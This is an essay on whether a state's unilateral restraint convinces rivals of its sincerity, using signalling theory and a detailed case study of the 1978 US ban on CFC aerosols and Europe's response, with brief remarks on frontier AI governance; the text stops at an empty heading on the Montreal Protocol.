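# Unilateral Restraint at Home as a Signal of Sincerity Abroad: CFCs, Weapons and the Lessons for AI

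## What does it take for restraint at home to convince a rival abroad?

Unilateral restraint is a limit that a state puts on itself without an agreement obliging other states to do the same. It may cover a product, a weapon or a line of research, and it may take the form of a law or a moratorium, a halt that a new decision can end. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that damage the ozone layer, nine years before the Montreal Protocol set common limits on them. During the Cold War both superpowers at times stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty requiring it, and in 1985 the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev did so alone. Governments now face a similar choice over frontier AI, meaning the most capable artificial intelligence systems of the day and the work of developing them.

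Unilateral limits may do some good directly, since fewer aerosol sprays or weapons tests mean less harm. Their advocates usually also hope that a rival government will see the limit, conclude that the state behind it is sincere, and become more willing to limit itself.

Rivals often respond to each other's one-sided decisions. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley's remark that nobody negotiated the arms race, as each side decided on its own to build missiles and the other responded. Sibley asked whether one-sided steps towards peace could work as well as one-sided steps towards war had.

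Restraint at home might not convince a rival because states limit themselves for many reasons. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, note that a government may want to relieve pressure at home, put pressure on an adversary, save money, leave its leader a legacy, or prepare the ground for a treaty. A rival that sees only the limit has to guess the reason for it.

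### What a rival has to infer

Suppose a government bans a profitable industrial solvent on the ground that its fumes poison people far beyond the border. A rival country makes the same solvent. The rival's officials can read the law, and with some effort they can check that the factories have closed. They cannot see why the government passed it. When they ask whether the government is "sincere", they could be asking any of three things:

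- Does it believe in the danger?
- Will it pay to reduce the danger?
- Does it mean to exploit a rival who follows its example?

To be convinced, a rival must believe that a government fears the danger, will bear the expense of reducing it, and is not seeking an advantage over the rival. A government can fear the danger but do little because it wants others to bear the expense. It can also spend heavily without believing in the danger, because voters are frightened and an election is near. A government that truly fears a solvent may also see that a ban would shut out foreign suppliers and leave its own firms with the market for a replacement. With a weapon, the rival may worry that the state will use the rival's pause to pull ahead in secret. Scholars of international relations use the term reassurance for persuading a rival that one has no such plan. This is the hardest of the three to achieve,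 because a government can fear a danger and still be hostile to the countries that share it.

Even a rival who grants all three points may think the government is sincere but wrong about the solvent. The ban is evidence about the fumes only if the rival thinks the government knows something the rival's own scientists do not. If both sides read the same journals, the ban adds little evidence.

A rival that is certain a ban is sincere and will last may still not copy it. It can keep its own factories running and sell to the customers the other side has abandoned. Trust may therefore make reciprocation (matching restraint, with or without a treaty) both safer and less necessary. A government can also match a limit it regards as a trick, because the limit suits it anyway.

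### Talk, signals and indices

A government's announcement that it is worried gives a rival little reason to change its opinion, because an indifferent or hostile government could make the same announcement just as easily. Economists call such statements cheap talk.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2024) describes a bargaining model in which diplomatic statements carry some information even when no sacrifice backs them. States know that a threat over one issue can damage relations on all the others, so a state that cares only mildly about the issue has a motive to keep quiet. This argument about threats applies only partly to reassurance. A false promise of goodwill usually improves relations at first, though it may sour them later, when the rival finds out. A deceiver who expects to gain before then has no motive to keep quiet.

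A costly signal is a step that a sincere state would take but an insincere one would find too burdensome to imitate. A sacrifice that hurts both kinds of state equally, and that both would willingly make, does not help a rival tell them apart.

The American political scientist Robert Jervis drew a related distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). The journal profile *Robert Jervis* describes it as one between signals of intention, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are behaviour too costly or too closely tied to the actor's character to fake. A minister's speech about the solvent is a signal, while the way the country runs its own hospitals, factories and budgets is closer to an index.

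Restraint at home is appealing as a signal largely because a government that passes a law for its own citizens, over the objections of its own manufacturers, is probably not doing so to impress foreigners. The law may be good evidence that the government believes in the danger but poor evidence about whether its intentions are hostile, since nobody drafted it with the rival in mind. Domestic laws also become less convincing once governments know that rivals watch them for clues, because a government can then pass one to impress a rival.

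### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997), the standard work on the subject, distinguishes two ways for leaders to attach a cost to a message. They can sink costs, by incurring them at once, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they fail to do what they said. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) points out that this distinction mixes up when the state bears the cost with whether the cost depends on its later conduct. Treating the two separately gives four kinds of costly signal.

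| | The state pays whatever it does later | The bill depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the time of signalling | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Paid afterwards | Installment costs | Tying hands |

Fearon and Quek were mainly concerned with threats, where the sender wants others to believe it will fight. Their examples have to be reversed for a domestic ban, where the sender wants others to believe it will hold back.

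A law that pays solvent makers a lump sum on the day the ban begins imposes a sunk cost, because the money is gone even if the legislature lifts the ban a year later. If the law also has the factories torn down, it no longer imposes a purely sunk cost, because returning to production would also be more expensive. According to Quek, Fearon himself conceded that pure cases are rare.

A state that ties its hands, by contrast, is penalized only if it breaks its word. Suppose the law allows no exemption from a ban unless the minister defends it in public and each legislator votes on the record. A government that wanted to drop the ban would have to answer to the families who breathed the fumes. Fearon calls this penalty an audience cost. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces the underlying idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that states could make commitments believable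 by making it very hard for themselves to back out.

The ban itself mostly imposes installment costs, which fall due over time as the country forgoes sales and pays inspectors each year. Most unilateral restraint works this way. When a state announces such restraint, it has paid almost nothing, and the rival must guess whether it will keep paying, since repeal would end the costs. Quek concludes that a revocable installment signal may need hand-tying to support it, and in his survey experiments the credibility gain from installment costs was weak.

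A government pays reducible costs at the start and can recover them by keeping its promise. It might, for example, spend public money on plants that make a substitute for the solvent, which will be profitable only if the ban holds. This gives the rival a solid reason to expect the ban to last, but less reason to read it as a sign of concern, because the government might have wanted the substitute business all along. Anything else that makes restraint profitable has the same two effects.

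A statute would combine several of these kinds of signal. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank that has applied the four kinds to AI, classifies licensing and registration rules as sunk costs, public commitments to test models as tying hands, continuing verification as installment costs, and investment in more interpretable models as reducible costs. These categories overlap, since a licensing scheme also needs staff every year, which is an installment cost.

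*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the four kinds of signal can reassure as well as threaten. It considers an extreme case in which the United States acquires AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival and wants them to believe that it would not do so. Sunk costs work poorly here. Both a peaceful and an aggressive America would want to stop rivals from striking first, and the aggressive one would gain more from the delay because it plans to use its advantage afterwards, so it would accept any cost that the peaceful one would. Installment costs fail for the same reason. Tying hands could work in principle, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state might not care about foreign opinion. They rate reducible costs among the more promising signals, if the costs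 can be made large enough.

Whether restraint convinces a rival depends on how much a state could gain by deceiving it, because a state with more to gain will do more to look harmless. Feigning worry about a solvent or spray cans wins at most a share of a market, so a modest sacrifice may be enough to distinguish sincere states from insincere ones. Voters also have their own reasons to defend a health law, so the threat that they would punish a government for abandoning it is more believable than it would be for a pledge made to foreigners. A limit on a decisive weapon has neither of these advantages.

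Patell and Guest raise a further difficulty, which they call type shift. Signalling models normally treat a state's character as fixed, but governments lose elections and leaders change their minds, sometimes because they have become more powerful. A rival may read today's government correctly and still learn little about the one in office five years from now.

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how US policymakers read Soviet gestures of reassurance, argues that whether a signal was costly does not explain why they believed some signals and not others. Leaders can pass costs on to the population. In his account, leaders persuade when they risk their own position by acting against a powerful constituency at home, such as the military. By that standard, a solvent ban that ruins the president's main donors is more convincing than one that ruins his opponents'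 donors, even if both cost the country the same amount.

### The arithmetic of belief

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a given act should move a rival. Let "sincere" mean here that a government is willing to pay to reduce the danger. The rival begins by giving 30% to sincerity. The government then adopts a mild rule, say a warning label, of a kind that 80% of sincere governments and 60% of insincere ones would adopt. (All the figures are invented.)

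Picture a hundred governments that look alike from outside. Thirty are sincere and 24 of those adopt the label. Seventy are insincere and 42 of those adopt it as well. Among the 66 that adopt it, 24 are sincere:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36%

The rival has moved from 30% to about 36%. Now replace the label with a rule so burdensome that only 50% of sincere governments and 5% of insincere ones would adopt it. Fifteen sincere governments and three and a half insincere ones remain:

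(0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%

Sincere governments are less likely to adopt the strict rule than the mild one, but adopting it is much better evidence of sincerity. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the adoption rates of sincere and insincere governments, which is 80 to 60 for the mild rule and 50 to 5 for the strict one. The strict rule will also make some sincere governments look insincere. Half of them decline it, and a rival who sees a government decline should lower its estimate of the chance that the government is sincere from 30% to about 18%.

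Most disputes over real cases are about the 5%, the chance that a government without the professed concern would have done the same thing. Suppose the rival learns that the country's chemical firms already hold patents on a substitute, and so raises its estimate of the chance that an insincere government would pass the strict rule from 5% to 40%. The same law, at the same national cost, now brings the rival's confidence that the government is sincere to about 35%. The rival may therefore see the ban as trade policy, even if people at home see it as heroic.

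The result also depends on the rival's initial estimate. A rival who starts by assuming only a 5% chance of sincerity will reasonably raise that to about 34% on seeing the strict rule, still well short of trust. Real officials may be more stubborn than the formula allows. In a separate essay on misperception, Jervis argued that the evidence from psychology and history overwhelmingly shows decision-makers fitting new information into the images they already hold. An official convinced of the other side's hostility starts with a low estimate and also finds reasons to raise the 5% chance that an insincere government would adopt the rule, such as obsolete factories or a close election.

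### Osgood's many small steps

If a single act has to be very costly to persuade anyone, few governments will try. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed an alternative in the early 1960s. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports that he told a Harvard meeting the arms race gave grounds for hope, because it proved that the great powers respond to each other's moves. He wanted one side's restraint to prompt restraint from the other in the same way, and called the scheme GRIT, for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction".

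Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprints the ground rules from Osgood's 1962 book. One side begins a series of concessions, announcing each one publicly beforehand as part of a deliberate policy and inviting the other side to respond in some form. It spreads the steps across different fields and places so that the opponent cannot predict the next one. It must sincerely intend to reduce tension, since Osgood thought that both allies and enemies would soon see through a pretence. It continues for a considerable time even if the other side does not respond, and takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

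GRIT seems to contradict the theory of costly signals, because an insincere government could also take the steps it calls for. *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, connects the scheme to President Kennedy's diplomacy of 1963 and describes each of Osgood's steps as small and reversible enough not to endanger American security.

Osgood could answer that several mild rules can convince a rival as well as one strict rule. One mild rule raised the rival's confidence in the government's sincerity from 30% to 36%. Eight mild rules would raise it to 81%, the same level as the single strict rule, if each were new evidence and as informative as the first. But if an insincere government adopts the first rule because it is easy and popular, it will probably adopt the next seven for the same reason, and the rival should learn hardly more from eight than from one. Osgood's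 instructions to act in varied fields and to persist without reward seem meant to meet this condition, since a government that only wants applause ought to run out of easy gestures or patience.

Sarah Bidgood, who argued in 2021 for a return to GRIT between Washington and Moscow, notes Nicholas Wheeler's objection that success in small steps doesn't guarantee good conduct when the stakes are higher. The temptation to cheat grows with each successful round, and a patient deceiver would behave well until cheating was worthwhile. Osgood seems to have taken this kind of worry seriously. Bidgood observes that his later list of ten criteria, from 1980, puts much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defects.

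Laboratory tests gave GRIT some support. Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, had 87 people play thirty rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a simulated opponent. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. The opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then switched to GRIT, to copying the player's last move, or to constant cooperation. Only GRIT drew cooperation, even from players whom the experimenters had classed as competitive. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had earlier built their version of GRIT from a general statement of intent, an announcement of each move and some retaliation against exploitation. This suggests that words can help when deeds promptly bear them out. Governments, however, seldom get as many rounds as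 the players did, and they disagree about what the last move was.

### How to tell whether a rival was persuaded

When a state restrains itself and a rival later does something similar, the example may not be the reason. To judge whether it was, we can ask what the rival's officials said in private at the time, what they then did, and what else could explain the rival's restraint.

A rival's private records are better evidence of whether it was convinced than its public statements, which are also meant to influence other governments. A foreign ministry may praise a ban that it thinks ridiculous, or dismiss as propaganda a moratorium that worries it. Cabinet minutes, cables and intelligence estimates from the time are also better than memoirs, which are written with hindsight. They still need careful reading, since officials also write memoranda to win arguments with colleagues. Different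 parts of a government may also reach different conclusions from the same evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo argues that a country's political leaders and its intelligence services attend to different indicators of an adversary's intentions. Bowen's dissertation is a useful model because it uses archives to establish whether American policymakers privately thought nine Soviet gestures of reassurance were genuine.

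Evidence that restraint convinced a rival has to include a change from what the rival was already doing or planning. A government that was about to close its solvent plants for lack of customers has conceded nothing by closing them. A change that comes soon after the restraint, in the same field, and disadvantages the rival is stronger evidence than a general warming of relations three years later. Other possible causes still need to be checked. The rival may have had new scientific findings, a change of leader or a shortage of money. Its manufacturers may have found a substitute, or its trading partners may have threatened sanctions.

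A signed treaty does not prove that restraint has convinced a rival. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes between international agreements as commitments and as costly signals. A state that trusts its rival completely has little need of the commitment. States often want binding terms and inspections because they do not trust each other, so signing a treaty may reflect distrust as easily as trust. Bowen examined nine Soviet gestures and judges that the Americans assessed four of them incorrectly. Two of those four came with signed agreements: the Austrian State Treaty of 1955, which ended the occupation of Austria, and the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972, a joint statement of rules for US-Soviet relations.

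The historian faces the same problem as the rival and can use the same calculation. Suppose that before looking at the treaty she thinks there is a 30% chance that restraint had persuaded the other side. If 80% of persuaded governments would have signed, and 60% of unpersuaded ones would have signed too because the terms suited them, the signature raises her estimate to 36%. A cable in which the rival's negotiator tells his own minister that the ban has changed his mind, followed by a concession he had refused the year before, would raise it much more.

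## Did the 1978 US ban on CFC aerosols persuade Europe?

The American ban on CFC sprays began with a June 1974 paper in *Nature* by Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine. They argued that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that filters out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. CFCs do not burn and react with almost nothing at ground level, so manufacturers used them to push deodorant out of cans, cool refrigerators and blow bubbles into plastic foam. According to Maxwell and Briscoe's business history, *There's Money in the Air* (1997), the argument built on the British scientist James Lovelock's finding that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. Molina and Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which turns ozone into oxygen. The chlorine survives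 the reaction, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

Molina and Rowland called in December 1974 for a ban on CFCs in hairsprays, deodorants and pesticides, although nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. They argued, in the words of IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), that it was better to be safe than sorry. They warned reporters that a 10% loss of ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018). The industry fought back hard, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, which owned more than half of American CFC capacity and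 nearly a quarter of the world's, asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. It warned that industries tied to CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, but promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat.

Consumers acted before Congress did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other large brands followed and advertised against competitors that had not. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month. Federal officials were slower, according to the timeline in NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. A government task force left the decision to a study by the National Academy of Sciences, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected an environmental group's demand for action because it considered the evidence insufficient. In September 1976 the Academy backed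 the hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer but advised the government to postpone regulation. A month later the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a phase-out anyway.

The three agencies issued their joint rule on 17 March 1978. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) gives the timetable. From 15 October 1978, chemical firms could no longer make CFCs for most aerosols. From 15 December, nobody could fill most spray cans with them, and from 15 April 1979, nobody could ship existing stocks between states. Shops could still sell what they already had.

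The rule exempted some inhaled medicines, contraceptive foams, insecticides, and sprays for electrical cleaning and aircraft maintenance. It covered CFCs only as propellants, so a can could still contain them as a solvent or an active ingredient. It did not apply to refrigerators, air conditioners, plastic foams or industrial cleaning. The EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to regulate cooling and the other commercial uses, but its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993) lists nothing between March 1978 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

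### What the ban cost

About half of all the CFCs made in the United States in 1977 went into aerosols (Singer, 2023, *Chlorofluorocarbons Are Banned in the United States*). The 1978 ban therefore outlawed the largest use of a profitable chemical, but much of the market had already gone. According to EPA figures, CFC releases from American sprays fell 41% before the rule existed, from 511 million pounds (roughly 232,000 tonnes) in 1973 to about 300 million pounds (136,000 tonnes) in 1977.

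Shoppers do not deserve all the credit for this. The agencies had proposed a phase-out in October 1976, so any firm planning its 1977 products knew that a rule was likely. Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had switched before the ban. That is hard to reconcile with the EPA's figure for 1977, which was still nearly three-fifths of the peak, unless most of the switching happened in the last months, when the rule was certain. *Social and Economic Implications of Controlling the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons* (Kendall, Bevington and Crayston, 1978), a study for the European Commission, reported that most American production had converted by October 1978.

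Most companies changed to the hydrocarbons propane and butane. Andersen and colleagues say, without giving a price, that these gases were so much cheaper than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched voluntarily. Converting the factories was expensive because hydrocarbons are flammable. Firms that filled cans had to invest in safety equipment and sometimes move out of town, which was harder for small firms than for large ones. Hydrocarbons were also poorer solvents, and a can with more than 45% flammable contents had to carry a warning that put buyers off. Once a firm had converted, it saved money on every can. American spray-can production rose in 1978, the year of the ban, for the first time since its peak in 1973.

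The chemical companies fared worse than the firms that filled the cans. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that the ban cost DuPont and other American producers 20% of the world market, while European firms such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) kept selling CFCs for sprays. American plants had too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade. The estimate probably overstates the ban's effect, because it includes some sales that the producers had already lost as consumers stopped buying CFC sprays.

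The ban's benefit to the ozone layer did not last. By the mid-1980s, growth in CFC use for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the earlier fall in American aerosol use. The ban covered only aerosols and did not limit total CFC use.

### How strong a signal could it be?

In 1978, a European official had good reason to accept that Americans believed in the danger. Three US agencies had acted on a risk that nobody could yet observe, against the advice of the country's dominant CFC producer. Sceptics could argue that politicians had only followed frightened voters, but that would still mean the voters sincerely believed in the danger.

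The ban was weaker evidence that the United States would give up much to reduce the danger. It restricted the use of CFCs for which cheap substitutes existed, and the largest brands had already begun to abandon that use. A government with only a mild concern might well have done the same. Producers bore a real cost for years, which makes it an installment cost in the scheme described earlier, but most of it fell on DuPont and almost none on the Treasury. By Bowen's standard, under which leaders persuade by taking on a powerful constituency, the ban was a somewhat credible signal because DuPont opposed it, but it would have been more credible in 1974, when DuPont's customers still sided with the company.

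Cooling and foam were a harder test than aerosols, because no cheap replacement was available. In April 1980 the Carter administration announced that it intended to freeze all American CFC production at the 1979 level, and in October the EPA published a preliminary outline of wider rules. Producers and users formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to stop them. The plan drew heavy criticism at hearings in July 1981, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for it. By then, observers in Brussels and London could see that the Americans would not accept a large expense to protect the ozone layer. They had also watched one administration replace another with different views, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call type shift.

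### Who followed

Singer credits the ban with making other countries more willing to discuss ozone, and says Canada, Denmark and Sweden soon passed similar laws. Norway also restricted CFC sprays. The order of events makes it doubtful that the American example persuaded all of them.

Sweden adopted its ban earlier in 1978 than the United States did, although it took effect only from 30 June 1979. In October 1978 Canada had a voluntary reduction and was still drafting rules, and a Macmillan textbook dates Canada's first CFC regulation to 1980. In July 1980 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, PACE (1980), listed the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands as countries that had taken or were preparing measures against CFC sprays. The Dutch measure was modest. Andersen and colleagues count it as a ban, but the EPA, writing at the time, described it in 1978 as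 a requirement to label the cans. International discussion had also begun before the American rule, since Washington hosted a meeting on controls in April 1977.

Most of these governments also had little CFC industry to protect. Denmark was the only follower with a ban that belonged to the European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, and it bought its CFCs from other members. The manufacturers that reported their sales to the American trade association made more than 90% of the world's output, and none of them had plants in Sweden or Norway. In a country without CFC plants, an aerosol ban meant some trouble for the firms that filled cans but no loss to any chemical plant. Five EC members (France, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) made CFCs, and none of them banned CFCs from sprays in response to the American rule.

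The countries that followed the United States are therefore weak evidence that its ban persuaded others. The ban may have influenced them, or they may have read the same research and found it easy to act.

### The European rule of 1980

The EC did respond in its way. On 30 May 1978, ten weeks after the American agencies issued their rule, its ministers passed a resolution asking member states to stop their industries from adding capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two compounds that mattered most in sprays. After a conference in Munich that December, which recommended a significant reduction as a precaution, the ministers agreed in December 1979 on something firmer and adopted it formally the following March. The operative text, in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 26 March 1980 concerning chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1980), has two parts:

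- No member state may let its industry increase capacity to produce CFC-11 and CFC-12.
- By 31 December 1981 each must cut the amount of these CFCs used to fill aerosol cans by at least 30% from the 1976 level.

Kendall and colleagues had examined three options open to the ministers: a ban on inessential CFC sprays within three years, the same ban within five years, and a 50% cut over three years, followed by a ban if the science still warranted it. They thought five years was enough for a smooth change but three was rather short. The ministers chose a smaller cut than any of these.

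The ministers also chose a cut that European firms had nearly made already. That June, the European Commission (1980) reported to them that aerosol sales had fallen by 22.8% between 1976 and 1979, before the decision took effect. To comply, the industry as a whole had to cut another 12,712 tonnes in two years. It had been cutting about 13,450 tonnes a year without any obligation.

The yearly figures come from the European Commission's *Chlorofluorocarbons in the environment* (1982), a progress report to the same ministers. They are in tonnes of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the 1981 figures include Greece, which had just joined the Community.

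| | 1976 | 1977 | 1978 | 1979 | 1980 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales for aerosols in the EC | 176,914 | 162,568 | 150,424 | 136,552 | 126,442 | 116,139 |
| Change from the year before | | −14,346 | −12,144 | −13,872 | −10,110 | −10,303 |
| Sales for all other uses in the EC | 67,105 | 70,418 | 81,013 | 83,009 | 90,386 | 93,626 |
| Production, including small imports | 326,433 | 319,107 | 307,033 | 304,238 | 295,718 | 300,144 |

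By the end of 1981, sales of CFCs for aerosols were 34.4% below the 1976 level, and the Commission reported that the Community had beaten its target. But sales fell more slowly in the two years after the ministers agreed on the cut than in the three years before. If the decision had any effect on total sales, it may have been to keep the decline going. The largest yearly drop came in 1977, before both the ministers' decision and the American ban of March 1978, so the ban cannot have caused it. European fillers were blending cheaper hydrocarbons into their products and customers were buying fewer hairsprays and deodorants, but the Commission said it could not separate the two effects. Publicity about ozone, much of it from America, may explain some of the decline.

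Growth in other uses offset about 44% of the fall in aerosol sales. Sales for foam rose by 52% between 1976 and 1981, and sales for solvents and miscellaneous uses nearly doubled from a low base. Exports also rose by 5.6% over the same period, so total production fell by only 8.1%.

The limit on capacity bound producers even less. The ministers set it at 480,000 tonnes in the annex to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 15 November 1982 on the consolidation of precautionary measures* (1982). This was the amount that every line, including those that made CFCs only seasonally, could make if it ran for 24 hours a day on an average of 332 days a year. Production in 1981 had been 300,144 tonnes, so European firms could have raised their output by 60% without breaking the rule. At 3% growth a year, they would have reached the limit after about sixteen years.

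Governments could still point to the EC decision when someone at home asked for further limits. In June 1980 the Conservative MP Sir David Price asked whether the British government would limit inessential CFC sprays. The minister replied with only a summary of the EC decision and a note that a copy was in the library (Hansard, 1980).

### What Europeans made of American motives

The Commission sent its 1980 and 1982 papers to ministers rather than to American negotiators, and the public could read them only later, when the Community opened its archives. They are less frank than a cable or a minister's diary, but they show what officials thought their own governments needed to know. They mainly discuss the science and the cost to Europe, and hardly mention the American motive.

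The Commission compared American and British calculations of ozone loss and found them close. The US National Academy of Sciences expected that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16.5% of the ozone. British models, run on similar assumptions, gave 11%, 13% and 16%. The British doubted that such models could be trusted. Most treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, and one British model's result ranged from 6% to 22% when scientists varied a single poorly known quantity, the rate at which gases move up and down. Meanwhile, measurements showed that ozone over the northern hemisphere had been rising since 1963, for reasons nobody knew.

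British scientists had also calculated that if the world stopped emitting CFCs at the start of 1983 rather than 1979, ozone loss would peak at 0.6% instead of 0.5%. The Commission's adviser concluded from this that a five-year delay was acceptable, though he doubted that five years would settle the matter.

European officials had the American scientists' reports, so they did not need the ban to learn that those scientists were worried. Nothing in the Commission's analysis suggests that officials thought Washington knew more than the reports contained.

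For a while the science seemed to support the Europeans. An international committee of ozone experts lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 15% in 1979 to about 10% in 1980 and to between 5% and 10% in 1981. By 1983 the American Academy estimated a loss of only 2% to 4%. A European ban adopted in 1979 to match the American one would have been harder to defend by then.

A ban would also have done more economic harm in Europe than in the United States. Aerosols took 70% of CFC-11 and CFC-12 sales in the EC in 1977, compared with 38% elsewhere. Kendall and colleagues calculated that an aerosol ban would leave European CFC plants running at less than 40% of capacity, too little to stay viable, so some would have to close. They expected a net loss of at most 3,000 of the 43,000 jobs in the aerosol industry and about 800 of the 2,300 in CFC manufacture. Up to 2,000 more were at risk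 in fluorspar mines, which supplied the raw material and lay mostly in rural areas with little other work. The mines had already lost much of their export trade because of American regulation. The job losses would have been small for a community of nine countries, but the firms and regions that faced them were easy to identify. In 1980 the Commission warned that cuts much beyond 30% would probably cause social and economic problems.

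Richard Benedick's history *Ozone Diplomacy* reports another European explanation for American policy, that American firms had substitutes ready to sell and wanted a rule that would force everyone to buy them. Benedick (2005), in testimony to the US Senate, dates his appointment as chief American negotiator to 1985, so he is an important witness to the talks from then on but did not lead the earlier ones.

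Other accounts also place the suspicion years after the 1978 ban. Maxwell and Briscoe write that European producers were wary of DuPont when it supported international limits in 1986, because they feared a technical breakthrough. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, reports the same suspicion of that decision. Robert Reinstein, an American trade negotiator who joined the talks in 1987, recalled suspicion on the American side too. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, he said Benedick thought the EC was shielding ICI because ICI had no substitutes yet.

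If any European made this charge about the 1978 ban, it was weak. A mixture of propane and butane replaced CFCs in American spray cans, and European firms could buy it as easily as American ones. DuPont had fought the ban, and its spokesman complained that the timetable "leaves us without a short-term replacement for aerosol products". The Commission itself reported in June 1980 that no fluorocarbon substitute fit for large-scale general use had yet emerged.

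One fact supported the suspicion. Falkner reports that DuPont spent some $70 million on substitutes research in the second half of the 1970s, and a competitor might reasonably have wondered what the research had produced. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, it had produced chemicals that were either too toxic or too expensive to sell while CFCs remained legal. DuPont stopped funding the programme in the early 1980s, which counts against the suspicion.

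European firms gained something from the American ban, though less than a common account suggests. The advantage in sprays went to CFC makers, who kept customers that their American competitors had lost. Between 1976 and 1978 the EC's share of world CFC-11 and CFC-12 output rose from 41% to 43% because its output fell more slowly than production elsewhere. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), a student essay that shares its title with Benedick's book, repeats the argument that Europe won a competitive edge because it could go on using cheap CFCs while Americans paid for more expensive substitutes. That would be true of refrigerators, but in sprays the substitute was cheaper than CFCs.

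The ban did change what some European companies did, because anyone selling sprays in the United States had to leave out the CFCs, and European exporters did so. Andersen and colleagues, several of whom worked for years to eliminate these chemicals, point out that the European aerosol industry was at the same time denying that alternatives existed. By then the American rule had shown that the change was feasible and cheap. This evidence was perhaps more useful than a sign of American sincerity to a government that had doubted its own industry's cost estimates, but European governments made little use of it in the first half of the 1980s.

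### Two home rules become two treaty proposals

In January 1982 governments met in Stockholm to begin drafting an ozone treaty under the United Nations Environment Programme. Over the next three years the talks split between the EC, which had not banned CFC sprays, and countries that had banned them or were preparing to restrict them. These countries, which included the United States, Canada, Sweden, Norway and Finland, became known as the Toronto Group after the city where they met. They wanted the treaty to restrict CFCs in aerosols. The EC wanted the terms of its own 1980 decision, which were a cap on production capacity and a 30% cut in aerosol use.

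Each side proposed controls that would fall mainly on the other. A worldwide aerosol ban would have required nothing new of American firms, which had already lost that business, but would have eliminated 55% of the EC's domestic CFC sales. The European plan would have required nothing new of European firms, which had met the aerosol target in 1981 and could have grown for years under the capacity limit. The US had already cut aerosols more deeply than the EC was offering to.

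A state that proposes its own existing law as a treaty shows little about how much it cares about the problem, because a government that cared only about its companies' competitiveness would propose the same thing. European producers could see the American plan as an attempt to make them share a loss that DuPont had suffered alone. They could see it this way even if the Americans were sincere, since a government that had banned sprays to protect the ozone layer would also want other countries to ban them, and its chemical companies would want this even more.

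Each side had a fair objection to the other's rule. The EC's limit was so high that it would not restrain producers for a long time. The aerosol ban did not cover foam, cooling or solvents, and American experience was showing that growth in those uses could cancel the reduction from sprays. A low limit on total production would have met both objections, but neither side was offering one.

The negotiators did not resolve their differences. In March 1985 they agreed on the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed governments to cooperate on research and exchange information. The convention set no limit on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex, in a list of substances that might affect the ozone layer. Seven years after the American ban, the EC's rules for its own producers had not changed since 1980.

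## What produced the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and what part did the aerosol ban play?

The Vienna conference of March 1985 set no limit on CFCs, but the delegates adopted an American proposal asking the UN Environment Programme to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding treaty in 1987. American support was uncertain. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, a study of the Reagan administration's quarrels over ozone, relates that Allen Wallis, a senior State Department official for economic affairs, advised Secretary of State George Shultz to withhold authority to sign even the Vienna Convention. Wallis feared that it would lead to international regulation, as it did thirty months later.

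### What the governments agreed

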